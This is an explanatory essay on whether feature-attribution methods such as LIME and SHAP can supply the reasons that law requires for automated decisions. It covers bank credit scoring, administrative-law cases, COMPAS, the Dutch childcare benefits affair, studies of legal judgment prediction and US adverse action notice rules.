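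A scoring model also produces only a number, and the refusal follows because people at the bank set the cut-off at 450. The inputs are therefore at most the model's evidence for a prediction. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) presents a method that treats a network's neurons as reasons for or against propositions and calculates how strong each one is. Intervening on the neurons changes the network's behaviour as the method predicts. The method also gives the neurons content, which *Making AI Intelligible* points out a reason must have. This is better evidence about the inside of a network than LIME can offer. But a reason to believe that an applicant will default is not yet a reason to refuse her, because that depends on how much risk the bank ought to accept.

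In his later dissertation, *Decision-makers without Reasons* (2026), Graff makes the much broader claim that no existing or foreseeable AI system has moral reasons, because such systems do not share in a human "form of life", a term from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. According to Utrecht University's *PhD defence Joris Graff*, he holds that people can make moral choices because they belong to a community whose members learn from each other and hold each other responsible. This broader claim is harder to assess, and it isn't needed to settle a dispute about credit scores. A large language model can at least produce answers to follow-up questions, so the argument about such questions doesn't exclude it as easily as it excludes a scoring rule.

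Graff's suggestion that attributions are causal explanations may also be too generous. The philosopher Páez argues that explainability, as AI researchers use the word, has little in common with the traditional understanding of scientific explanation. *Explaining Explanations in AI* instead compares explainability methods to scientific modelling. On that view, an attribution is a simplified model of another model, and people should judge it by how well it serves a particular purpose.

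### Reasons produced after the fact

Lawmakers have tended to assume that a model's output rests on reasons that can be found. A Canadian bill of 2022 would have entitled people to "the reasons or principal factors" behind an automated prediction about them. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, quote the bill and argue that programs such as LIME and SHAP cannot supply what it would have required. They call the explanations these programs give "insincere-by-design". The programs are said to give the motivating reasons behind a decision, but another algorithm constructs the explanations afterwards, and they may not match what produced the decision.

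They make three complaints. Several explanations can fit the same decision, so a person cannot safely plan by any one of them. The explanation may not identify the factors that actually led to the decision. It therefore cannot support blame or praise, which depend on what moved the decision-maker. For example, an officer's letter may tell an applicant that he turned her down over a missed payment. If he honestly thought she had missed it, she has been unlucky, but if he turned her down because she is a woman, she is entitled to resent him.

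The complaint about false factors applies most clearly to LIME, which explains a substitute model fitted to the real one. SHAP runs the real model, and its figures for the bank's rule are exact because the rule has only three inputs. But the figures still depend on the baseline, since income had the smallest figure against one baseline and the largest against another.

As a remedy, Babic and Cohen recommend what they call interpretable models, such as linear regressions and shallow decision trees, which people can read directly. They accept that in some fields this would mean using a less accurate model. An interpretable model would reveal the true factors, but it would not meet Graff's objection. The bank's points rule is about as transparent as a model can be, and the applicant can check every step on the way to 300. Yet it was the people who wrote the rule, not the rule itself, who regarded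 a short credit history as a bad sign. Babic and Cohen's argument is about faithfulness, which a better method or a simpler model could improve, but neither would give the model a point of view.

### Is this a double standard?

Human decision-makers are not transparent either. Judges and loan officers sometimes reach a conclusion by instinct and find arguments for it afterwards, and nobody requires them to explain the brain processes behind it. Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, reports that critics call explainability requirements in medicine ad hoc because doctors' own decisions are often opaque.

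Zerilli uses the complaint to argue for parity. An institution that replaces a person with a machine should by default hold the machine to the same standards. Brains and neural networks are both too complicated for anyone to follow step by step. He imagines a town council that bans tall buildings. Scanning its members' brains at crucial moments before the vote would tell residents far less than the two or three considerations that influenced the majority, such as protecting the area's recreational facilities.

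Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, similarly compares an opaque model to a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a scan. The neuroradiologist can point to the plaques in one region of the brain, her training on thousands of scans, and her record of accurate diagnoses. Peters thinks these are strong justificatory reasons, and that the model could in principle offer the same kind of support if an explanation program highlighted the features behind its output.

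The comparison works well for a diagnosis, because another radiologist can look at the highlighted region and judge whether the plaques are there. It works less well for a loan refusal, because refusing is partly a choice about whom to lend to. A model's record of accurate predictions supports the claim that the applicant is likely to default, but highlighting the inputs behind that prediction doesn't show that the choice was a good one.

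The council example, too, supports a different conclusion from Zerilli's. The council's members put forward their statement as their grounds, and residents can hold them to it. The nearest equivalent of an attribution would be a statistician's analysis of the members' votes, showing how much each feature of a building raised or lowered its chances. Residents might find that analysis very useful, particularly if it contradicted the official statement, but they would not accept it as a substitute. Asking the bank for its grounds as well as its attributions therefore demands the same of it as people already demand of councils.

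Peters had identified another difference between people and explanation programs in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*. He argues that people who give reasons for a decision then regulate their own conduct to fit those reasons, which makes the reasons informative even if they began as rationalisations. If an officer tells the applicant that her card balance was the problem, she and his colleagues can remind him of that reason next time. A program that explains a model's output does not make the model's later outputs fit the explanation.

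A scoring rule that gives identical applicants identical scores may still need self-discipline, because its scores can conflict with the explanation a customer received. Under the version of the bank's rule with an extra penalty for middling card use, an applicant who read "card use −90" and paid off a little of her balance would lose points. An officer who had complained about her balance and then marked her down for reducing it would have to explain the inconsistency.

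### How a decision is reached and how someone defends it

Philosophers of science distinguish how a person arrives at an idea (the context of discovery) from what supports it (the context of justification). The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists accepted the structure because of the evidence for it, and the daydream had no bearing on whether it was right.

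The same distinction applies to judgments. A judge may feel sure of the outcome before consulting the law, and the written opinion can still be sound if the statute and the facts support it. An attribution belongs on the discovery side, since it concerns how a score came about. It can still be relevant to whether the decision was right, because a decision can be flawed by the way it was reached. Zerilli mentions a parole officer who has an undisclosed connection to a prisoner and stands to gain from his release. That connection is a reason to reopen the case, however well the officer argues for release.

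Legal scholars disagree about how much this matters when a machine decides. Sarid and Ben-Zvi (2023) criticised the argument that human and artificial decision-makers are equally inscrutable. They argue that the lack of a biochemical account of an official's brain does not matter, because such an account would do nothing to justify a decision. They say that motivating reasons matter in administrative law, meaning factors that count in favour of a decision and that the official actually considered. People are not black boxes in that respect, because one can ask an official for her reasons, take her answer as revealing them, and examine the decision in light of it. Slosser and Olsen (2025), who quote Sarid and Ben-Zvi at length in their *Internet Policy Review* reply, *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, take the position to imply that a system without motives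 cannot supply justifying reasons at all.

Slosser and Olsen agree that the law requires justifying reasons but deny that these have to come from anyone's motives. An official's motives are private and may have nothing to do with what makes her decision lawful. When asked to explain it, she reconstructs her institution's grounds for it, not her own. They conclude that only the quality of the justifying reasons matters, and that a black-box system could meet the requirement if it gave reasons as good as a person's. They suggest that such a system might even be preferable, because people tend to invent flattering explanations of their own conduct, which is partly why the law came to require reviewable reasons.

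They seem to be right about whose reasons count. A clerk who turns down an application because the rules require it does not make the refusal unlawful by privately enjoying it. But the quality of the reasons cannot be all that matters. Suppose the Finnish lender had used a language model to write its customer a careful letter about affordability. The letter might have passed any test that considered only its wording, but the lender would still never have asked about his income, and he would still have got the credit if he had been a woman. A justification has to cite the grounds on which the institution actually acted. Sarid and Ben-Zvi protect that requirement by insisting on factors that someone "actually considered", and a bank can meet it without anyone knowing a clerk's private motives. Slosser and Olsen also worry about persuasive but false explanations, and they look to robust institutions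 to guard against them. Such institutions would need a way to compare the stated grounds with what the system did, and an accurate attribution is one way to do that.

### Evidence about the bank's reasons

*Explanation and the Right to Explanation* argues that what people want from such a right is difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead. But customers and regulators can also ask the bank's staff why they decided to predict default, why they collected certain facts, and why they set the cut-off where they did. Their reasons for these choices are the institution's reasons, and an attribution can be evidence about them, roughly as a till receipt is evidence about a shop's pricing policy.

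Suppose the bank's written policy is that the length of a credit history should matter much less than income. The attributions relative to the average applicant were −60 for history and −40 for income. If the baseline were stated, those figures would give the applicant or an auditor grounds to ask whether the bank was following its policy. They would not prove that it wasn't, because income outweighs history when the applicant is compared with approved applicants instead. The figures also could not be the bank's reasons, because they would be the same whatever the policy was.

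Baum and colleagues' example fits this weaker claim better than the claim that the system has reasons of its own. Once Herbert has considered the explanation and made his decision, he can cite the considerations that he took to justify it. Those are now his reasons, and he can answer for them. When a bank refuses loans automatically, no person decides each application as Herbert would, so the bank has to study its model's behavior beforehand and decide which patterns it is prepared to defend.

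Sometimes an institution will find a pattern in its model that it cannot yet defend. Zerilli describes a medical model that associated asthma with recovery from pneumonia, probably because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. Nobody could have learned that explanation from the model. He accepts that nobody can yet explain some correlations in this way, but thinks it would be rash to dismiss them all. If a bank's model marked a customer down because of such a correlation, an attribution could correctly identify the input, but the bank would still have to admit to the customer that it did not know why the input should count against her.

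## Why must courts and public bodies give reasons, and can attributions take their place?

A loan applicant refused by one bank can try another, but a pensioner has only one benefits office and a defendant cannot choose a different judge. Courts and public bodies can also compel people in ways that a bank cannot. They are generally expected in law to justify their use of that power, and the duty to give reasons long predates automated decisions.

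### What reason-giving is for

In *The Case Against Explainability*, Hofit Wasserman Rozen, Niva Elkin-Koren and Ran Gilad-Bachrach identify four purposes of the duty to give reasons. They consider whether explaining a model's output to the person affected could serve each one.

One purpose of giving reasons is to improve the decision. An official who has to write down her reasons takes more care and tends to avoid decisions she could not defend to colleagues or a court. Wasserman Rozen and her co-authors conclude that explanations of a model's output largely fail to serve this purpose, because a model is not subject to this pressure and does not use the explanation.

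Reasons also support due process, the right to notice and a hearing before the authorities take away something important. They help a person prepare a challenge and estimate its chances, and they leave a record for a court to review. The paper finds explanation programs inadequate for this purpose too. LIME and SHAP produce clues that an expert must follow up, and many people would struggle to read the charts. The institution that supplies the explanation is often the person's opponent, so it has an interest in choosing a method that makes it look good.

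The duty to give reasons also expresses respect for human agency. It treats people as capable of judging what the state does to them, even when they have no further appeal, and it treats the decision-maker as someone who acts on reasons. Replacing the official with a machine removes the respect for the decision-maker. The paper also doubts that a machine can acknowledge anyone's autonomy, but leaves the question open.

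The remaining purpose is to strengthen the decision-maker's authority, because people accept decisions more readily when given reasons. The paper finds that explanation programs serve this purpose very well, and language models even better, and describes this as dangerous. It cites research in which people complied more willingly with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification. An explanation could therefore win acceptance for a bad decision, and the paper concludes that a right to explanation may sometimes do people more harm than good.

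The verdict on better decisions is the weakest of these. Having to explain decisions puts pressure on the people who choose a model's inputs and set its cut-off, even if it has no effect on the model itself. The paper acknowledges that explanations might influence these people, but it offers only a guess that the effect is small and leaves the question to later research. The Finnish lender's points system suggests that the effect could be considerable. The lender's managers would have found it hard to keep scoring customers by mother tongue if every rejected customer had received the list of points.

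The conclusion about due process also seems too strong. Few claimants can read a benefits statute unaided either, so they rely on lawyers and advisers. A clue can be valuable if it leads an adviser to ask for the right file. The conflict of interest is harder to answer, because the adviser would still depend on an explanation that the other side had produced.

Even so, attributions lack the generality that all four purposes require. The paper quotes the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who observed that a reason is typically a rule or principle broader than the decision it supports. An official who refuses a benefit because the claimant has savings above 3,000 pounds commits her office to refusing the next claimant with the same savings. Peters argued that an attribution, by contrast, does not regulate anyone's later conduct.

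### The duty in American and European law

American courts can set aside an agency's action if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading case on this standard is *State Farm*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1983. The federal road safety agency had ordered carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seatbelts, then withdrawn the order. It reasoned that most carmakers would choose detachable automatic belts, many passengers would detach them, and the rule might therefore save few lives.

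The Court found this explanation inadequate. The agency had ignored that an automatic belt protects a passenger until someone detaches it, whereas a manual belt protects only a passenger who remembers to fasten it. It had also failed to explain why it did not require airbags or belts that nobody could detach. It had therefore not shown the "rational connection between facts and judgment" that the law requires.

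This review is narrow. Judges may not substitute their judgment for the agency's, and they will uphold a poorly written decision if they can reasonably follow the agency's reasoning. But they do look for a link between the facts and the agency's choice. An attribution links the facts only to a score and cannot explain why the agency rejected the alternatives.

American law also restricts when an agency may give its reasons. Under *Chenery* (1943), courts judge a decision by the grounds the agency relied on at the time, and they disregard better ones its lawyers think of later. An attribution that an agency computes only after someone complains would be hard to reconcile with this rule, unless the agency had already adopted the grounds the attribution describes.

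Courts do not normally investigate what an official was thinking, but they can reject a reason that the evidence shows to be a pretext. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the reason appeared contrived. An attribution could help expose a pretext, for instance if an agency said it selected claims for audit by size but the attributions showed that the claimant's postcode mattered most.

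The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state the reasons they are based on, and the Charter of Fundamental Rights makes giving reasons part of the right to good administration. The EU's Court of Justice requires a statement that shows the institution's reasoning clearly enough for the person concerned to know why it acted and for judges to review the decision. The statement need not cover every point of fact and law.

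These provisions bind the EU's own institutions, but national authorities have a similar duty when they apply EU law. In *Heylens* (1987), French authorities had refused to recognise a Belgian football trainer's diploma, relying on a committee's opinion that gave no reasons. The Court held that he was entitled to know the reasons, so that he could decide with full knowledge of the relevant facts whether to go to court.

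An attribution could help with that decision by showing a person which fact to dispute. Judges hearing the case would also need to know which legal criterion the authority had applied and whether the fact satisfied it.

### A sentence, a benefit and a flight

In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after consulting COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. COMPAS had rated him high risk. The program's maker treated the weights as a trade secret, and Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score without knowing how it had been calculated.

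The state's supreme court rejected his argument in 2016. It noted that the score came from his own answers and public records of his criminal history, and that he could check their accuracy. But it also ruled that a risk score may not determine a sentence, that the judge must name other factors that independently support the sentence, and that the report must carry warnings, including that the score relies on data about groups.

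Checking the inputs would reveal another person's conviction recorded in the file by mistake, but not whether COMPAS gave an input unreasonable weight. If an attribution had shown that Loomis's criminal record contributed most of his score, for instance, he could have objected that the judge was counting it twice, once directly and once through COMPAS. But even a perfect attribution would not have justified six years in prison, because a sentence also depends on how serious the crime was and what punishment it deserves.

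The court rightly left that justification to the judge. But a judge who has seen a high score can nearly always find other factors to cite, and nobody can easily tell whether those factors alone would have led to the same sentence.

A federal court in Texas was more troubled by secrecy. Houston's school district used a vendor's confidential algorithm to rate teachers and identify poor performers for dismissal. In 2017 the court allowed nine teachers and their union to pursue a due process claim, because the teachers could not check their scores without the equations and data.

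In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, officials did not know why the software had selected a family. The tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded back years of benefits, which ruined many of them. From 2013 it used a model to score applications for risk, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and an official reviewed those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the official received no information about what had raised the score. Parents who asked for their files got pages of blacked-out text.

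The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. Attributions might have alerted an official that citizenship was raising the risk scores. Another cause of the disaster was that the tax authority reclaimed a family's entire benefit over small paperwork errors, under a reading of the law that the country's highest administrative court accepted until 2019. The parents needed someone to question that rule, and it would not have appeared in an explanation of the risk score.

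In June 2022, the Court of Justice dealt directly with opaque software in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19). A Belgian human rights group had challenged the rules under which EU countries screen airline passengers' records for signs of terrorism and serious crime. The software compares each passenger with databases and "pre-determined criteria", and staff then review every match. In 2018 and 2019, at least five in six of the people it flagged were false matches.

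The Court upheld the screening but narrowed it. It held that criteria are not pre-determined if a self-learning system can change them, or their weights, without human intervention. It added that the opacity of such systems might make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone, which could deprive that person of an effective remedy. The authorities may keep the criteria from a passenger during the administrative stage, but she must be able to understand how they work well enough to decide whether to sue. If she sues, the judges and, unless state security prevents it, the passenger must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program applied them.

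SHAP might show why a program had flagged a passenger, which would address part of the Court's concern about remedies but not its point about pre-determined criteria. Officials must set each criterion in advance so that they can check whether it is discriminatory or too broad. An attribution is produced after a match and identifies the inputs that affected it, so it can't show that anyone had considered beforehand whether those inputs should count. However, the ruling interprets the wording of one directive and does not ban machine learning from public administration in general.

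### Do attributions match the law's reasons?

Researchers can test attributions against the reasons in court rulings, because judges write down which facts they relied on. Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024), in *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*, used 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They trained a language model to predict from the facts of a case, for each article of the human rights convention, whether the court found a violation, rejected the claim or faced no such claim. They then calculated an attribution for each paragraph of the facts, once with Integrated Gradients and once with a method for finding what separates one outcome from another. They compared these attributions with the paragraphs that the judges had cited.

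The reported correlations lie between 0.003 and 0.094 in absolute value, whereas attributions that closely followed the judges' reasoning would have had a correlation near 1. Importance scores assigned at random reached 0.045. In one custody case, the model correctly predicted that the court would reject a claim of unfair trial, but Integrated Gradients gave the most weight to a paragraph describing how pleased the child had been to see the applicant, which, if anything, supported his claim.

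Either the attributions misdescribed the model, or they were accurate and the model did not reason like a court. Staliūnaitė and her co-authors investigated the model by erasing legal concepts from its internal representation of the text. Experts had labelled these concepts in several hundred cases. The model's predictions did not become significantly worse, so it apparently had not depended on the concepts.

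That evidence is weaker than it sounds. The largest fall, 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, is large, and a statistical test on so few labelled cases could easily miss a real effect. The model also found only 87 of the 842 claims that the court had rejected, and a better model might rely on better grounds. But a lawyer could not have used these attributions as a guide to the court's reasons, whichever explanation for the mismatch is correct.

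With real cases, nobody can be sure what rule a model should have learned, so Steging, Renooij and Verheij used an invented law in *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*. It pays a pensioner's costs of visiting a spouse in hospital if the pensioner meets six conditions. One is a minimum age of 60 for women and 65 for men. Another is that the pensioner must live less than 50 miles from the hospital if the spouse is an in-patient, and at least 50 miles from it if the spouse is an out-patient.

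They generated thousands of applicants, each with 12 relevant facts and 52 irrelevant ones, and trained small neural networks to decide who was eligible. Then they built tests in which applicants met every condition except possibly one, so a network could do well only if it had learned that condition. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions for networks with one hidden layer.

| Training data | Ordinary test | Age test | Distance test |
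|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 applicants | 98.97 | 52.14 | 50.05 |
| 50,000 applicants | 99.80 | 60.22 | 64.44 |
| 50,000 applicants, where the ineligible fail just one condition | 99.64 | 98.51 | 97.17 |

The network in the second row scores almost perfectly on ordinary cases but gets more than a third of the hard ones wrong. Most ineligible applicants in its training data failed several conditions at once, so it could reject them without learning every condition. A network that applied only four of the six conditions could in theory score 98.95 per cent.

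SHAP showed that the network with the least training data was flawed. The type of patient and the applicant's gender were missing from its 20 most important inputs, and distance looked no more important than the irrelevant facts. But for the network trained on 50,000 ordinary applicants, SHAP ranked distance and type of patient highly, as it should for a network that had learned the law, even though this network was using those facts incorrectly. LIME, which the researchers tried on 120 individual cases, did not contradict SHAP.

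A more detailed plot, with distance separated by type of patient, might have revealed the error, but an official would have to start from the legal rule to know that the plot was worth making. The special tests start from that rule, and *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (2021), by the same researchers, applies them in three domains. The tests work best where a rule is precise enough for someone to generate cases that meet it and cases that don't, which is easier for a benefits office than for a human rights court.

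More recently, in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) tested two programs that pick out the passages behind a model's prediction. One legal expert selected passages from ten human rights cases, and another judged whether the expert's and the programs' selections supported a finding of violation and whether they were sufficient for that finding. One program's selections failed both tests in nine of the ten cases, and the other's failed both in seven.

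The program that failed seven times had the best scores of any method on the study's main measures of faithfulness. Many of the passages were fragments such as "stated that, based", so part of the failure was in presentation, which better software could fix. The study was also small, with ten cases and one judge. Still, it is a clear example of a method doing well on a technical measure while producing nothing that a lawyer would recognise as a reason.

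Models may also learn from how judges write after reaching a decision. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,158 claims from British employment tribunals, using summaries of the published judgments. It listed 200 phrases that give away the outcome, such as "claimant failed to". A model given only these phrases scored 56.07 out of 100, against 62.27 for a model given the full vocabulary. An accurate attribution for such a model would partly describe how tribunals write.

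Yet when Watson and colleagues removed the phrases and retrained the model, it still scored 61.62, so it could find other signals in the facts. It is uncertain how much of the giveaway language they removed, because a language model compiled the list of phrases and its choices matched a law professor's on only 53 per cent of a small sample.

Large language models can write out their reasons in sentences, which seems closer to what the law requires. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, asked GPT-5.4 to decide 22 recent freedom of expression cases, and law students rated its reasoning. Giving the model an expert's description of the steps that the court follows raised its rating for thoroughness from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5. However, the model got 17 cases right with the steps and 18 without them, and always answering "violation" would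 also have got 17 right. The sample is tiny, but it provides no support for judging a decision by how well its written reasoning reads.

*JPO* (2026) describes a more demanding test, using criminal cases. Legal experts changed one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the quantity of drugs, and the researchers checked whether the model's verdict changed as the law required. Models trained on explanations that worked forward from the facts did markedly better than models trained on explanations written to fit a known verdict. A court could understand a test like this without knowing anything about attributions, since lawyers routinely ask whether a case would have been decided differently on other facts.

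### From prediction to policy

Public bodies also make rules for whole populations, and attributions can mislead them in another way when they do. Suppose a regulator learns that card use is the most important input in banks' models of default, and therefore considers forbidding anyone to draw more than half of their card limit.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 borrowers, 240 use more than half their credit limit. Of these heavy users, 52 default (about 22 per cent), compared with 48 of the other 760 (about 6 per cent). A model trained on card use alone would correctly give heavy use a large attribution, because it raises a borrower's predicted risk from the average of 10 per cent to 22 per cent. If the regulator ran the model on 1,000 borrowers with no heavy users among them, the model would predict 63 defaults instead of 100.

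But suppose that 200 of the borrowers have lost their jobs, and that 30 per cent of them default, compared with 5 per cent of everyone else. Card use does not affect anyone's risk, but it is more common among people without work, 160 of whom are heavy users, compared with 80 of the people with jobs. These assumptions produce the same 52 and 48 defaults. The cap would prevent none of them, and it might cause more if people who could no longer use their cards turned to more expensive loans.

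Now suppose instead that interest on card debt drives people into default. The cap could then prevent 37 defaults. The data, the model and the attributions are the same under both assumptions, so the regulator can't use them to work out which is true. It would need other evidence, ideally from a lender that had varied its customers' limits at random.

The central question in *State Farm* was causal. The road safety agency had to judge whether automatic belts would cause more people to be wearing a belt in a crash, and it could not have answered that by knowing which features of cars best predicted deaths. Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, accepts that machine-learning models do not usually support the causal statements that agencies often use to justify their decisions.

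Researchers have nevertheless used importance scores to advise governments. In 2020, Haug, Geyrhofer and colleagues compared thousands of measures across 79 territories in *Ranking the Effectiveness of Worldwide COVID-19 Government Interventions*. They combined four methods. One was a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, which gave each type of measure an importance score. They advised that less disruptive measures could be as effective as a national lockdown.

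The researchers had good reason not to rely on the random forest alone. Governments often closed schools, banned gatherings and shut borders within days of each other, while infections were rising. A measure can therefore help a model predict infections whether or not it reduces them. The other three methods at least estimated how much each measure lowered the rate of spread, but they too used data from governments that chose when to act. Agreement among the four methods makes a coincidence less likely, but it doesn't remove a bias they share.

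Some public decisions need only a prediction. The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses a model to identify veterans at high risk of suicide so they can get help sooner. The model has to find the right people, but the department does not need to know why they are at risk unless it wants to change the conditions that cause the risk.

### Can an agency justify the model instead?

In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, the American legal scholars Coglianese and Lehr (2018) argue that agencies can meet their legal duties without explaining how a model reached each output. They distinguish fishbowl transparency, which lets the public see what the government is doing, from reasoned transparency, which explains why it acted. They believe an agency can usually satisfy the demand for reasons by stating what it designed the model to achieve and showing that the model achieves it.

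For a decision about one person, they think the agency should disclose the model's error rate on test cases, evidence that the software ran as intended, and the data the agency holds on her, so that she can correct mistakes in it. They also welcome methods for explaining individual outputs, but do not think the law requires them.

Coglianese compares a model to a thermometer. An inspector who fines a food company for storing meat at too high a temperature must show that the thermometer is accurate, but need not explain how it works. He adds that the Supreme Court has told judges to defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Agencies would still have to show that they had considered the main design options and tested the result.

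This is a strong argument about which tool to choose. An agency that has found a model more accurate than its existing process has a reason to adopt it that no attribution could supply. That reason may also be the best answer to a claimant who objects to automation itself.

The comparison with a thermometer is less convincing for individual cases. The law on food storage sets a temperature, and anyone can check the thermometer against another one. There is no comparable standard for checking a model that predicts whether someone is disabled. Coglianese suggests validating a model against the results of the current process, but if officials have been wrongly rejecting people with a certain illness, a model that also rejects them will pass. A low average error rate can also hide a high error rate for one group. And a low error rate, like a medicine's trial results, does not show whether the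 model was right about a particular person.

Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, base their objection on what agencies have done. Programmers had built mistaken rules into American benefits systems, usually by accident. The systems then cut off people's benefits without explanation and kept no audit trail to show why. Court review was of limited value because people tend to defer to a computer's findings. Coglianese and Lehr could reply that they are defending responsible automation and that these agencies would fail their test. This is fair in principle, but it makes their position depend on agencies doing tests that many have neglected.

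Another objection concerns the choices an agency makes before it has a model to test. In *Is the Administrative State Ready for Big Data?*, Murillo and Wagner (2021) argue that complex models can hide how an agency framed a problem and how much judgment went into the design. They think that public comment and court review, which should bring such choices into the open, sometimes reward agencies for obscuring them. A validation report can show that a model predicts benefit fraud accurately but omit that the agency chose to look for fraud rather than for families claiming too little.

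Courts may also defer less to agencies than Coglianese expects. In 2024 the Supreme Court suspended a federal plan to limit air pollution that drifts across state borders. The Environmental Protection Agency had worked out the limits for 23 states together, and the Court thought it had probably failed to explain why they would still make sense if some of those states dropped out. The Court objected to the lack of explanation, not to the accuracy of the agency's calculations. Agencies will often face the same demand for an explanation when they use a model on people who differ from those in its training data.

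Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that courts or legislatures have the capacity or insight to supervise agencies' algorithms from outside, and proposes that agencies develop an internal law to govern them. An agency's own reviewers could do more with attributions than most claimants could, because they can run the model themselves and compare the results with the statute. If they found that citizenship was raising the risk scores of families claiming childcare benefits, they could stop the agency from using it before anyone received a demand for repayment.

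## What must a lender in the United States tell a rejected applicant?

A lender in the United States normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give its specific reasons or tell her she can request them. The duty is the same whether a loan officer or a neural network made the decision, and it dates from a time when scoring systems were mostly tables of points.

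### Where the duty comes from

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), passed in 1974, banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress extended the ban to race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, and gave rejected applicants a right to reasons. The Senate committee behind the amendments expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their rejections. It also wanted applicants to learn where their credit was weak and to have a chance to correct any wrong information the lender had used.

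Lawyers call the lender's statement an adverse action notice. A lender must also give one if it closes an account or worsens its terms. The lender can include its reasons in the notice or just tell the applicant that she has a right to them (Federal Reserve Board, 2011). If the notice doesn't include the reasons, she has 60 days to ask for them.

Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to state its principal reasons. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), an advocacy group for low-income consumers, points out in a letter to members of Congress that citing internal standards or a failure to reach the qualifying score is not enough. If the bank in the running example were American, it could not simply write that the applicant scored 300 and needed 450. That would be true and would identify the test she failed, but it would not tell her what had lowered her score.

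The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which took over the regulation from the Federal Reserve in 2011, publishes official comments on how to comply. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to accurately describe factors that the lender considered or scored. The lender must name every factor that was a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if she may not see what it has to do with creditworthiness.

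The reasons must also come from the stage that the applicant failed. Suppose she passed the scoring stage but a loan officer then rejected her over the missed payment in her file. The letter would have to name the missed payment. Even an accurate attribution of her score would explain only the scoring stage, which she passed.

If a lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires it to name the company that supplied the report and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of her file if she asks within 60 days. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries about her. Those factors explain the score and not the lender's decision, so listing them does not satisfy ECOA. An applicant may therefore receive two similar-looking lists,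 one describing the credit-scoring model and the other describing the lender's own model.

If a rejected applicant's file contains a stranger's missed payment, she can use the lender's stated reason and the name of the credit bureau to find the error. People refused a flat or a bank account are worse off, because ECOA's duty to give reasons covers only credit. The National Consumer Law Center notes that they get a notice only if the landlord or bank used a consumer report, and that this notice need not contain reasons. Many courts have also held that consumers cannot sue under the credit-reporting law over a missing notice. The Center wants Congress to require reasons in these cases too, and to give people a right to dispute them.

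### From a score to a letter

A lender can turn a model's output into a notice by calculating how much each input contributed to the score, ranking the contributions, grouping related inputs, keeping the few largest and matching them to standard sentences. Each step discards information the applicant might have wanted.

Under the CFPB's comment, a lender may calculate the contributions by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. It may also use any method that gives substantially similar results to either. Both comparisons are feature attributions, with different baselines. In a table of points where the factors do not interact, they give exactly the same numbers as Shapley values calculated with the same comparison group.

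Both methods assume that each factor has its own points, but the bank's 60-point penalty is for combining heavy card use with a short history. A lender could use Shapley values to divide the penalty, but the result would still depend on which of the two groups it chose for comparison, and the comment allows both. Suppose that people who barely passed earn 45,000 on average, use 52 per cent of their limit and have six years of history. Compared with them, the applicant's card use counts for −24 instead of −90 and drops from first place to last.

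Ranking then removes the sizes of the contributions, so −90, −60 and −40 become first, second and third, just as −188, −1 and −1 would. A reader may also treat the ranking as a list of things to fix, and wrongly expect that fixing the first would have been enough. With the average applicant's card use, she would still have been 30 points short.

Grouping matters when a model has several inputs that measure nearly the same thing. Suppose the bank replaced its one measure of card use with three: her current balance, the share of her limit that she has drawn, and her highest balance of the past year. If these contributed −35, −30 and −25, history and income would head the list. A bank that named two reasons would then not mention her card, although card use lowered her score more than anything else. Adding the three together would put card use back at the top but hide how much each measure contributed.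 If her highest balance was recorded wrongly, the reason "card use" would not direct her to the error. The lender also decides how broad the groups are, and could merge her card use and the length of her history into a single reason called "credit record".

Listing only the largest few factors does no harm when there are three, but a machine-learning model may have hundreds. If fifty inputs put the applicant 190 points below average and the four largest account for 60 of those points, a letter listing those four would omit the other 130. It would look exactly like a letter whose four reasons explained everything. The comment sets no fixed number of reasons, but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. It does not define how large a contribution must be to count as a principal reason. Shanklin and colleagues analyse a bank procedure that compares notices of a fixed length,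 so the number of reasons does not depend on how many factors mattered.

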